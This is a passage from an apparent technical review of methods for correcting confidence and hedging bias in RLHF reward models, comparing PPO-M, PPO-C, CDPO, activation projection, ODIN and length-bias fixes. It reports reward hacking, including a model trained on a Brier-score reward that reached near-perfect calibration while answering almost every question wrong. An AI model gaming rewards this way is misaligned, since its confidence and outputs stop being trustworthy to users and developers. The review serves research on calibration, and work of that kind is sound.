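Giving every answer a confidence of 9 does about as well as PPO-M in every setting. PPO-C clearly beats that rule on Llama3-8B but not on Mistral-7B. Giving every answer an 8 beats both methods in every setting. Choosing 8 requires some knowledge of the model's accuracy, and nobody would deploy such a rule. But a rule that conveys nothing about individual answers can match these ECE results, so they don't establish that the trained policy's confidence scores convey much about them.

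There is also some direct evidence that PPO-M's improvement comes partly from replacing one favoured confidence score with another. Leng and colleagues looked at the probabilities the policies gave to each score on TruthfulQA. The policy strongly favoured 10 after ordinary PPO and favoured 9 after PPO-M.

The best-looking single result, Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA with direct answers, has the same weakness. ECE fell from 0.173 after ordinary PPO to 0.046 after PPO-C, while accuracy was about 77% in both cases and AUC barely changed, from 0.582 to 0.584. Average confidence moved much closer to average accuracy, but the confidence scores were no more useful for telling which 23% or so of the answers were wrong. The earlier SciQ example, in which Mistral-7B had a very low ECE but an AUC close to 0.5, used PPO-M.

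Other work on calibration describes the same pattern. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a method trained on few labelled answers had a low ECE but a lower AUC than the competing method. The paper attributes this to confidence that stayed near average accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a method that improves one of the two measures can make the other worse.

In an extreme example, Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the Brier score as its only reward. On questions adapted from HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.005, but it got practically every question wrong, which is a case of confidence reward hacking. When the reward also included a point for each right answer, the model was far better, with 63% accuracy, though its ECE was eight times as high, at 0.042.

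If a developer has to choose, a high AUC is more useful than a low ECE. If confidence scores rank answers well but run too high, the developer can map them to lower numbers afterwards, using a few hundred questions with known answers. This mapping can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives both the same score.

### AUC on each test set

PPO-M had higher AUC than ordinary PPO in 13 of 24 comparisons, two of them by 0.0001, and PPO-C had higher AUC in 16 of 24. These results don't support Leng and colleagues' further claim that both methods consistently achieve higher AUC.

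| Model and answer style | PPO-M has higher AUC than PPO | PPO-C has higher AUC than PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama3-8B, step by step | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Mistral-7B, step by step | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The only consistent improvement is on Mistral-7B with step-by-step answers, where average AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.60 under both methods. In the other three settings, the corrected models did better in 18 of 36 comparisons, as would be expected by chance. Many of the differences are also small for tests of this size. With 1,000 SciQ questions and about 110 wrong answers, the standard error of an AUC can be as large as 0.03. None of the results include a measure of variation between training runs.

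In a few cases, ECE and AUC both changed a lot, but one improved while the other got worse. On TruthfulQA with direct answers, PPO-C lowered Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.43 to 0.35, but AUC fell from 0.54 to 0.49. The model became less overconfident overall, but its confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The claim about AUC looks stronger with PPO + query as the baseline. PPO-M then has the higher AUC in 16 of 24 comparisons, and PPO-C in 19. On Llama3-8B, requests for confidence combined with the old reward model had lowered AUC almost to 0.5, and the two methods restored it to roughly the level of ordinary PPO. That is useful to anyone who trains with such requests, but the methods didn't add much information that the SFT model lacked.

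### Maths without working

Direct answers to GSM8K are a hard test because the model has to do a multi-step calculation without writing out the steps. Accuracy was between 8% and 12% for every policy in the main results, so a well-calibrated model would have given very low confidence scores almost every time. Instead, ECE was at least 0.796 for every version of PPO on both models, with the lowest value coming from PPO-M on Mistral-7B.

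On GSM8K, even the corrected policies must have had an average confidence close to 0.9. Average confidence can't exceed the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is 0.91 for Llama3-8B trained with PPO-C, and it must be close to that sum because a model that is right a tenth of the time has very little room to be underconfident. On CommonsenseQA the sum is 0.82, so the policy was probably more confident on GSM8K, where it got 10% right, than on CommonsenseQA, where it got 77% right. A separate AUC for each set can't reveal this because it never compares answers from different sets. A developer whose users will ask mixed questions should also calculate one AUC over all the answers together.

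Working step by step helped more than either correction. For Llama3-8B trained with ordinary PPO, it cut ECE on GSM8K from 0.88 to 0.26, almost entirely because accuracy rose from 11% to 74%. Accuracy and ECE added up to more than 0.99 both with and without it, so the model's confidence may well have been just as high when nearly all its answers were wrong.

### Effects on general ability

A policy could become less overconfident and also become a worse assistant, so Leng and colleagues ran MT-Bench and Arena-Hard on all the models.

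| Method | Llama3-8B: MT-Bench | Llama3-8B: Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B: MT-Bench | Mistral-7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.34 | 10.0 | 7.65 | 9.2 |
| PPO | 8.00 | 14.6 | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| PPO + query | 7.81 | 13.4 | 7.83 | 11.7 |
| PPO-M | 8.05 | 14.1 | 7.95 | 9.9 |
| PPO-C | 7.87 | 13.7 | 7.92 | 11.4 |

The corrected models kept most of PPO's gains. PPO-M on Mistral-7B kept the least, about half of the small improvement on Arena-Hard. Leng and colleagues say that PPO + query did worse than the other PPO methods, and suggest that this was because repeating one instruction made the training prompts less varied. Their comparison fits the results for Llama3-8B, but on Mistral-7B, PPO + query had the highest Arena-Hard score of all.

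They tested the explanation by varying how many single-turn prompts carried the instruction, using PPO-M on Llama3-8B. MT-Bench fell from 8.05 with the instruction on 25% of prompts to 7.88 on 50% and 7.74 on all of them. Calibration hardly improved. With direct answers, average ECE was 0.37, 0.40 and 0.36, respectively, and average AUC was 0.56, 0.54 and 0.58. Four times as much practice at stating confidence made little difference, so a lack of practice probably did not hold PPO-M back. The rise and fall in ECE also hints at how much results can vary for no clear reason. It is more than half as large as PPO-M's advantage over ordinary PPO in the same setting.

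A developer could vary the wording of the instruction to avoid the loss in general ability. This would also help because the test prompts use the same scoring scale as the training prompts and nearly the same wording. The results therefore don't show whether a policy trained with PPO-M or PPO-C would give sensible percentages when expressing its confidence, or hedge a doubtful answer without being asked how sure it is.

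### CDPO and the effect of extra data

CDPO, which applies the confidence-contrast pairs directly to a DPO model, gave the best results in the study. Because CDPO also trains the model on more preference data, Leng and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on the same data as a control. The table again shows averages over the six test sets.

| Model and answer style | ECE: DPO | ECE: DPO + data | ECE: CDPO | AUC: DPO | AUC: DPO + data | AUC: CDPO |
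|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, direct | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B, step by step | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Llama3-8B, direct | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Llama3-8B, step by step | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The extra data alone account for more than half of the reduction in ECE on Mistral-7B, but almost none of the reduction on Llama3-8B. Without the control, the confidence-contrast pairs would have appeared about twice as effective on Mistral-7B as they really were.

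Unlike PPO-M and PPO-C, CDPO consistently improved AUC. It beat the original DPO model in all 24 comparisons and the control in 21. In three of the four settings, its ECE was also slightly better than it would be if every DPO answer were given a confidence of 8. An AUC of 0.66 is modest, but it means that low confidence is some evidence that an answer is wrong.

Mistral-7B's results on SciQ with direct answers show why ECE and AUC need to be read together. The control has an ECE of 0.015 and an AUC of 0.52, while CDPO has an ECE of 0.097 and an AUC of 0.72. CDPO's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones far better, but its ECE is worse because its overall confidence level is wrong. Rescaling could correct that.

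Some of the claims made for CDPO are too strong. Leng and colleagues say that it cut Mistral-7B's ECE by over 50% on TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA and Professional Knowledge, but this holds fully only for CommonsenseQA. The cut was about 40% on Professional Knowledge, and on TruthfulQA it was 64% with direct answers and 46% with step-by-step answers. CDPO also did not always preserve accuracy. With step-by-step answers, Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 65% to 57% on Object Counting and from 58% to 53% on GSM8K. The control's accuracy also fell on both, though by much less on Object Counting.

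CDPO's advantage over PPO-M doesn't prove that DPO is a better place to correct the bias. CDPO trained the policy on many more responses with confidence scores than PPO-M did, and the Llama3-8B runs also started from different models.

### Tests by other researchers

The group that invented the methods produced all of these results, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A limited search found no later papers that use PPO-M, PPO-C or CDPO as baselines, but it may have missed some.

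Later papers cite the study but mostly compare other methods. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* lists it among methods that add a calibration term to a reward for correct answers, and describes that term as a proper scoring rule, which makes honest confidence the best strategy. That description doesn't fit PPO-C, which needs no answer key and uses a linear adjustment that favours extreme confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes models to state their confidence and is presented mainly as an alternative to two other training methods, SaySelf and LACIE. SaySelf estimates confidence by sampling several responses to each question, and LACIE uses preference data with confidence labels.

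*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports results on larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, for some of the methods that need an answer key. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B's ECE was 0.27 before training, 0.23 after training on correctness alone and 0.13 after training with the paper's own method. Before training, average AUC was 0.76 for Qwen3-14B and 0.80 for Qwen3-32B, compared with about 0.56 for the SFT models used by Leng and colleagues. The test questions differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the models alone. But if newer models do start with more informative confidence, PPO-M and PPO-C could do more harm to them, because a reward that pushes confidence towards the extremes could erase distinctions that the older models never made.

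## Separating confidence from quality inside the reward model

PPO-M retrains the whole reward model, while PPO-C corrects its scores without changing it. A developer can also change how the reward model represents confidence internally. Fein and colleagues do this to an already trained reward model by removing the part of its internal state that encodes hedging. A developer could instead train the reward model with separate outputs for quality and confidence, then discard the confidence output. Researchers have tried this for length, but a version for confidence would face extra difficulties.

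### Finding and removing a direction

A reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the final-layer activations $h$. The reward head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so the score is $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $b$ is a constant. If hedging always shifts the activations in roughly the same direction, and the weights have a negative dot product with that direction, hedging lowers the score.

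To find the direction, Fein and colleagues write each answer in the plain and hedged forms of the ordering test. They record the activations at the last token of each version, average them over all the hedged versions and all the plain ones, and take the difference, rescaled to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{plain}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{plain}} \rVert}$$

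Every answer appears in both groups, so its topic and correctness largely cancel out. The method needs no training and little data. Fein and colleagues used 500 questions from each of three datasets and 1,172 from BigBench, then tested the result on other questions.

Null-space projection then removes the component of the activations along $p$ before the reward head computes the score:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

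Setting the strength $\alpha$ to 1 removes the direction completely. To remove several directions, the developer first makes them perpendicular with the standard Gram-Schmidt procedure, so that any overlap between them isn't counted twice, and then subtracts one such term for each. If the developer contrasts each of the labels "low", "medium" and "high" with the other two on the same answers, the three differences add up to zero, so only two of them are independent and the developer should drop the third.

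When the reward head is a single linear layer, projecting the activations has the same effect as changing the weights to

$$w_{\text{null}} = w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p$$

The developer can therefore make the edit once, save the new weights, and use the result like any other reward model. The formula also shows that, on the examples used to find $p$, the edit multiplies the average difference in reward between hedged and plain versions by $1-\alpha$. A strength $\alpha$ of 1 reduces the average penalty for hedging to zero, and a strength of 1.5 turns it into a bonus half as large as the original penalty.

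### An example in two dimensions

Suppose there are only two activations, and the reward head gives them weights of 1 and −0.5. The plain right answer to the sprint problem has activations (3, 1), and the plain wrong answer has (2, 1). Hedging changes these to (2.7, 5) and (2.3, 5).

The hedged versions average (2.5, 5) and the plain ones (2.5, 1), so the difference is (0, 4) and $p$ is (0, 1). Projecting out $p$ at full strength sets the second number to zero.

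| Response | Activations | Original reward | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, right | (3, 1) | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3.0 | 3.25 |
| Hedged, right | (2.7, 5) | 0.2 | 1.45 | 2.7 | 3.95 |
| Plain, wrong | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Hedged, wrong | (2.3, 5) | −0.2 | 1.05 | 2.3 | 3.55 |

The original reward model scores the plain wrong answer above the hedged right one. Full removal fixes this and puts the four responses in the order that the conditional target specifies. They end up in that order because hedging also slightly lowered the first number for the right answer and slightly raised it for the wrong one. Those effects cancel in the average, so they are not part of $p$ and the projection doesn't remove them. Without them, full removal would have made the reward neutral. At a strength of 1.5, both hedged answers score above both plain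 ones, a new bias in the opposite direction.

### Results on hedging

Full removal greatly reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost when the right answer was hedged, and how often it preferred the plain version of a right answer to the hedged one. The percentages are averages over the four datasets, calculated from the published results.

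| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge | Prefers plain version, questions it ranks correctly | Prefers plain version, questions it ranks wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 points | 98% → 65% | 94% → 39% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 points | 95% → 72% | 74% → 33% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 points | 97% → 68% | 92% → 48% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 points | 99% → 63% | 91% → 39% |
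| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 points | 70% → 59% | 54% → 40% |

After the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged right one in 31.9% of GSM8K-MC comparisons, down from 73.5%. The newer models' accuracy without the hedge, calculated by adding the remaining penalty to their accuracy with it, stayed within a point of its original value, so the gains didn't come from making these models worse at judging plain answers.

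The more interesting result is in the last two columns. Before the edit, the four newer models nearly always preferred the plain version, even on most questions they got wrong. Afterwards, they tended to prefer it when they could identify the right answer and the hedged version when they couldn't. Fein and colleagues say this holds for every model. That is true of the averages, but on GSM8K-MC, Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the plain version 60.8% of the time on questions it got wrong. The two-dimensional example suggests that the large average penalty had hidden a smaller effect that depends on the answer, and that removing the average exposed it.

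The size of the remaining differences determines whether this is good enough for training a policy, but the study reports only how often each version scores higher. In the example, the leftover effect of hedging is 0.3 in either direction. With $\beta = 0.05$, that would change the optimal policy's odds of hedging by a factor of about 400. Skywork-Llama-8B still gives a higher score to the hedged version of about 35% of the right answers it can identify, so a policy optimized heavily against it could learn to hedge on many of them.

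### Results on confidence labels

The results for explicit labels vary much more. Fein and colleagues found directions for "low", "medium" and "high" and removed them at three strengths. They then repeated the suffix test, which measures whether a reward model prefers a higher label on questions it gets right than on questions it gets wrong.

| Reward model | Before | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
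|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for both Qwen models and made Skywork-Qwen-8B the best of the five, but it cut the correlation by more than half for the two Llama models, which had started with the highest values. Half-strength removal raised the correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B and left Skywork-Llama-8B almost unchanged, moving it from 0.350 to 0.353, well within the reported uncertainty of 0.009.

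Projection harms a reward model when its useful sensitivity to confidence lies along the direction being removed. Suppose changing the label from "low" to "high" raises the reward by 3 for correct answers and lowers it by 1 for wrong ones, and both effects lie along that direction. The reward model then prefers the appropriate label in both cases, even though the average effect looks like a bias towards high confidence (+1 if correct and wrong answers are equally common). Full projection removes both effects and leaves the model with no preference between the labels. Projection at half strength shrinks the effects to +1.5 and −0.5, so the model still prefers the appropriate label in each case.

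This fits the Llama results well. In the Qwen models, the part that tracks correctness probably lies mostly in other directions, so removing the average preference for one label reveals that part. The collapse at 1.5 occurs because the average preference comes back reversed, and a model that picks the same label almost every time can't show any correlation.

A developer can't tell in advance which case applies, so they have to measure several strengths on questions with known answers, choose one, and confirm the choice on different questions. Fein and colleagues saw a more extreme version of the same problem when they tried to remove a direction for agreeing with the user. On GSM8K-MC questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B would otherwise get wrong, its rate of accepting a user's correct suggestion fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. Its rate of accepting wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

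### Side effects and missing tests

Removing the hedging direction barely affected the reward models' general accuracy. Fein and colleagues report an average of 70.1% on RewardBench2 both before and after the edit, although their results for individual models average 69.8% after it because DeBERTa lost two points. The four newer models averaged 81.1% before the edit, 81.2% after it, and 81.0% with the label directions removed instead.

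The scale of the rewards changed much more. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses fell from 10.68 to 7.64 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B, and from 20.22 to 5.23 for another Skywork model. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change, because shrinking every gap leaves the ranking intact. But Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect on the policy as dividing $\beta$ by it. If the gaps shrink to about a quarter, the KL penalty becomes roughly four times as strong relative to the reward. A developer who swaps in the edited reward model should therefore rescale its scores or choose a new $\beta$. Otherwise, the policy may look less overconfident only because it learned less from the reward.

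The drop from 20.22 to 5.23 also means about three quarters of that model's average gap lay along the removed direction. Few benchmark responses are likely to differ that much in how they hedge, so the direction probably encodes more than hedging.

Fein and colleagues tested how well one direction captures hedging by training linear classifiers to tell hedged activations from plain ones. The classifiers had a 0.81 to 1.00 chance of scoring a random hedged response above a random plain one. After the researchers removed one direction and trained new classifiers, that chance fell to between 0.52 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. So one direction holds nearly everything a linear classifier can detect about this hedge. But every example used the same opening phrase, and other hedges might need other directions.

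Some evidence suggests that the edit generalises beyond that phrase. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases in which the edit changed a reward model's preference on RewardBench2, and had GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty expressed in each response from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for those preferred before. The shift is small but in the expected direction, though the ratings don't measure whether the extra uncertainty was justified.

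No one in this study trained a policy with an edited reward model. The best-of-N experiments, which come closest to real use, covered only the length direction. Lamparth and colleagues, who include three of the same authors, surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and say that none measured confidence in the optimised policy's responses. Leng and colleagues did measure it, so the survey presumably didn't cover their work. A best-of-N test of the hedging direction would take little compute. A developer could sample 64 answers to each maths question, select one with the original reward model and one with the edited model, and compare how often each selection is right and how often it hedges when wrong.

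### Training separate outputs: ODIN

Projection can only remove what a finished reward model has encoded along one direction. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a method designed for response length, trains the reward model to keep an unwanted feature separate from the start. Two reward heads take the same activations as input and produce a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to make the sum of the two scores predict which response people preferred.

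Nothing in that loss determines which head learns what, so ODIN adds two terms. One is

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, calculated over each training batch. This term is lowest, at −1, when the length head follows length perfectly and the quality head is uncorrelated with it. The other term, $|W_Q W_L^\top|$, is zero when the two heads' weight vectors are perpendicular, which encourages the heads to read different parts of the activations. The quality head could satisfy both terms by setting all its weights to zero, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights to prevent this. After training they discard the length head, and the policy learns from $r^Q$ alone.

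ODIN's reward model started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and was trained on about 22,000 preference pairs from OpenAssistant. A rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's. Among policies whose answers averaged 210 tokens or more, the best ones trained with ODIN scored higher than the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model, even when those runs also used a length penalty and limits on the reward. Eight students who rated answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

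However, the separation was incomplete. When the rejected response was the longer one, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing. One reason may be that ODIN measures the correlation between reward and length over batches that mix many prompts, while people choose between two answers to the same prompt. A reward can be uncorrelated with length overall and still favour the longer answer in many individual pairs.

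When other researchers later re-implemented ODIN, the policy they trained with it had a lower win rate than the model it started from. A result this poor may mean the re-implementation failed, so it is weak evidence against the method.

### What a confidence head would need

Chen and colleagues tested only length and left other kinds of reward hacking to future work. The obvious adaptation to confidence replaces the length head with a confidence head, and token count with a measure of how confident each response sounds. This design is untested, and its first difficulty is the confidence measure.

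Stated confidence is harder to measure than length, which can be counted easily and exactly for every response. Few responses give their confidence as a number unless the prompt asks for one, and word lists miss many cues. A second language model could rate each response, as GPT-5.1 did in the test of the hedging direction, but its mistakes would enter the reward model's training. The ratings would also have to treat plain statements as fairly confident, because readers rely on them nearly as much as on emphatic ones.

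Hedges are also rare in ordinary preference data. Zhou and colleagues found them in about 5% of responses. ODIN used batches of 128 pairs and calculated the correlation separately for chosen and rejected responses. At that batch size, each calculation would include only about six hedged responses and would be very noisy, so the developer would need to add many more hedged responses to the data.

A single scale from doubtful to emphatic could hide the bias. The older OpenAssistant reward model scored plain openings above both hedged and emphatic ones. Suppose a reward gives plain answers 1 point and the other two kinds 0, and hedged and emphatic answers are equally common. The correlation between reward and confidence is then zero, so the extra loss would correct nothing, even though the reward still favors plain answers over hedged ones. Separate measures of hedging and emphasis would avoid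 this.

### Why decorrelation can go wrong

A more basic problem appears when confident answers are right more often. Suppose half the answers in a dataset are confident and half are hedged, and that 80% of the confident answers are right but only 40% of the hedged ones are. An ideal neutral reward would give every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, regardless of wording. ODIN's loss would penalise this reward because it correlates with confidence, even though it does so only because the confident answers are more often right.

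To remove the correlation, both groups must have the same average reward. The closest match to the ideal reward subtracts 0.4 from every confident answer:

| Response | Share of the data | Neutral reward | Decorrelated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, right | 40% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Confident, wrong | 10% | 0 | −0.4 |
| Hedged, right | 20% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Hedged, wrong | 30% | 0 | 0 |

Each group now averages 0.4, and the correlation is zero. But the method would have replaced a bias against hedging with a bias towards it, because hedging any given answer now earns a bonus of 0.4, whether the answer is right or wrong. With $\beta = 0.05$, this bonus would multiply the optimal policy's odds of hedging by about 3,000.

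Decorrelation also removes evidence. When the reward model can't check an answer, the answer's confidence is a useful clue, since confident answers in this dataset are twice as likely to be right. Losing that clue makes a one-off ranking of existing answers less accurate. The loss does less harm in reinforcement learning, because a policy rewarded for sounding confident will soon sound confident about everything, and its confidence will stop being informative.

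The developer can avoid this problem by calculating the correlation only over confidence-contrast pairs. Each answer then appears once with high confidence and once with low, so confidence is unrelated to correctness. The neutral reward has zero correlation with confidence on these pairs, and the loss doesn't penalize it. Ordinary preference pairs would still teach the model to rank answers. Even then, discarding the confidence head could at best produce the neutral reward, which doesn't reward calibration.

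### Learned factors and edited neurons

Two more general methods separate unwanted features from quality, but the papers that introduced them did not test them on confidence. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) start with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a small set of numbers and learns to reconstruct the text from them. They divide these numbers into a group that may depend on a labelled unwanted feature and a group that must be independent of it. The reward model receives only the independent group.

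Under certain assumptions, this procedure provably recovers all the underlying factors that are independent of the unwanted feature, and nothing else. The feature must take at least two values and have a rich enough effect on the text. This is the wrong guarantee for confidence, because if confident answers are right more often, correctness is not independent of confidence, and the method would treat correctness as something to discard.

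Another version of the proof needs no label for the unwanted feature. It relies on several human raters and keeps only the factors that influence all of them. This fails for any bias that every rater shares, which could easily include a dislike of hedging, because nothing in the data distinguishes a shared bias from a shared standard of quality.

The experiments used a labelled feature and small models, BERT and GPT-2. In one, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" to training responses so that agreement usually accompanied correct answers, then weakened that link in the test data. Worst-case accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. The other experiment linked words about colour and size to positive and negative shoe reviews, and worst-case accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. The same set-up would work for confidence, using a phrase such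 as "I'm certain", and would be a sensible first test.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead. Their method, CIRM, selects neurons whose activity rises or falls with an unwanted feature across 500 benchmark examples. When the reward model scores a response, CIRM sets those neurons to their median values, so they no longer respond to the feature. It changes less than 2% of the neurons, most of them in early layers, whereas Fein and colleagues change only the final layer's output.

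CIRM targets length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Of these, exclamation marks are the closest to a confidence cue. When choosing between sampled answers, a 2-billion-parameter reward model favoured the one with more exclamation marks 67.6% of the time before CIRM and 61.9% after. For a larger reward model, in which CIRM edited far fewer neurons, the rate rose slightly, from 52.0% to 53.0%.

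Unlike Fein and colleagues, Shinoda and colleagues also trained policies. They used the edited reward models to label preference pairs, then trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on those pairs with DPO. TruthfulQA scores rose by 0.3 to 1 point in three of four cases and fell by 0.3 in the fourth. A developer could use a confidence correction with DPO in the same way, but the search for confidence neurons should compare versions of the same answer that differ only in how sure they sound. Across ordinary responses, a neuron that tracks how sure an answer sounds may also track whether the answer is right, and fixing the neuron's value would remove both signals.

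## Comparing the fixes with methods for removing length bias

Length bias is the tendency of reward models to favour long responses whether or not they are better. Researchers have studied it for longer than confidence bias and have tested more corrections on more models, so their results help show which confidence fixes are worth trying. The comparison is limited because a reward model should sometimes take confidence into account, whereas it can usually ignore length.

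Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, showed how much of RLHF's apparent benefit could come from length. They used PPO to train Llama-7B policies on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (answers to technical questions) and RLCD (dialogue). On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared responses of similar length. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored responses only on how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO, though the judges may favour long answers too.

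Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment for confidence, with a reward that depends only on how sure a response sounds. It would take little compute and show how much of a policy's apparent improvement confident wording alone can produce.

### Balancing the preference data

A reward model can learn to favour length if the chosen response is usually the longer one. Singhal and colleagues tried to remove that pattern from the data. They grouped the pairs by difference in length and made the distribution symmetric, so that the chosen response was, say, 40 tokens longer about as often as 40 tokens shorter. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and the correlation between reward and length.

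| Dataset | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation, original data | Correlation, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT and Stack, balancing removed the positive correlation but lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 points, which left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, it lowered accuracy by 7 points and left most of the bias in place.

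Balancing the preference data for confidence would make hedges equally common in chosen and rejected responses. This may achieve very little, because hedges were already almost balanced in the preference data that Zhou and colleagues searched, yet the reward model trained on those data still penalised them heavily. PPO-M's confidence-contrast pairs are a stronger correction because they train the reward model on which level of confidence to score higher, whereas balancing only removes a pattern from the data.

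### Pairing responses with the wrong prompt

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind DynaCF, try to remove many biases at once. They define an artefact as a feature that depends on the two responses but not on the prompt, such as length, bold text or a stock phrase. If 80% of chosen responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by favouring the longer response, without using the prompt.

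Their method adds comparisons in which this shortcut fails. For each preference pair, the developer draws two other pairs at random and treats all six responses as answers to the original pair's prompt. An on-topic response, even one that people originally rejected, beats an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses tie. This gives up to 14 new comparisons for each original pair, eight with a winner and six ties.

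The ties target artefacts most directly. When two answers to a history question are paired with a coding question instead, they still differ in length but neither should be preferred, so a reward model that prefers the longer one makes a mistake.

The extra data raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.61% to 84.15%. Liu and colleagues also trained policies by DPO with the ordinary and the robust reward model. The policy trained with the robust model had a higher MT-Bench score (8.31 against 7.27) and a higher length-adjusted win rate (52.49% against 33.46%).

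RRM should also weaken a general preference for confident wording, because it treats a plain answer and a hedged one as tied when both are paired with the wrong question. It targets only preferences that persist when the prompt changes, so the reward can still depend on whether confidence is justified. This makes RRM more compatible with the conditional target than most length methods are.

RRM's ties cover only off-topic responses, so a reward model could satisfy them and still score plain wording above hedged wording whenever the answer is on topic. Hedges are also rare in ordinary responses, so few of the ties would involve one. A developer would need to add hedged responses and then run the ordering test, which nobody appears to have done with RRM.

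### Giving the bias a model of its own

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train two reward models together, a main expert and a "bias-only" expert, and multiply their outputs:

$$\hat r(x,y) \propto r_{\text{main}}(x,y)\; r_{\text{bias}}(x,y)$$

This technique is called a product of experts. The training loss depends only on how well the product predicts people's choices, so training pushes the main expert less toward patterns that the bias-only expert already captures. The main expert is a 7-billion-parameter model. The bias-only expert has 560 million parameters and a higher learning rate, because small models trained quickly tend to learn simple patterns. Random noise in its input obscures the meaning of the text but not its length. The developer discards the bias-only expert before PPO and trains the policy on the main expert's scores.

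Ordinary PPO lengthened responses in all six combinations of three starting models and two datasets, and using the main expert's scores prevented 51% to 70% of that growth. For policies that started from Alpaca, human annotators preferred the new method to ordinary PPO 57% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. But the correlation between reward and length for the Alpaca reward model fell only from 0.18 to 0.14, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some bias may remain.

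This method relies on length being the easiest thing for the weak model to learn, since nothing in the method specifies length. The results suggest that the model learned more than length. In a test with experts of four sizes, the bias-only expert's accuracy was within one percentage point of the main expert's at every size. A model that had learned only length would be unlikely to stay that close to the main expert's accuracy as both grew.

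No one seems to have tried a product of experts for confidence, and the original design would not let the developer control which bias the small expert learned. Masking everything in the small expert's input except hedges, boosters and confidence scores would restrict it to confidence. But if confident answers are right more often, the small expert could still learn some of the reward that is due to correctness, as an ODIN-style confidence head can.

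### Penalties on length

A penalty is the simplest correction to the score itself. Singhal and colleagues used

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + \left(1 - \frac{|y|}{N}\right)s$$

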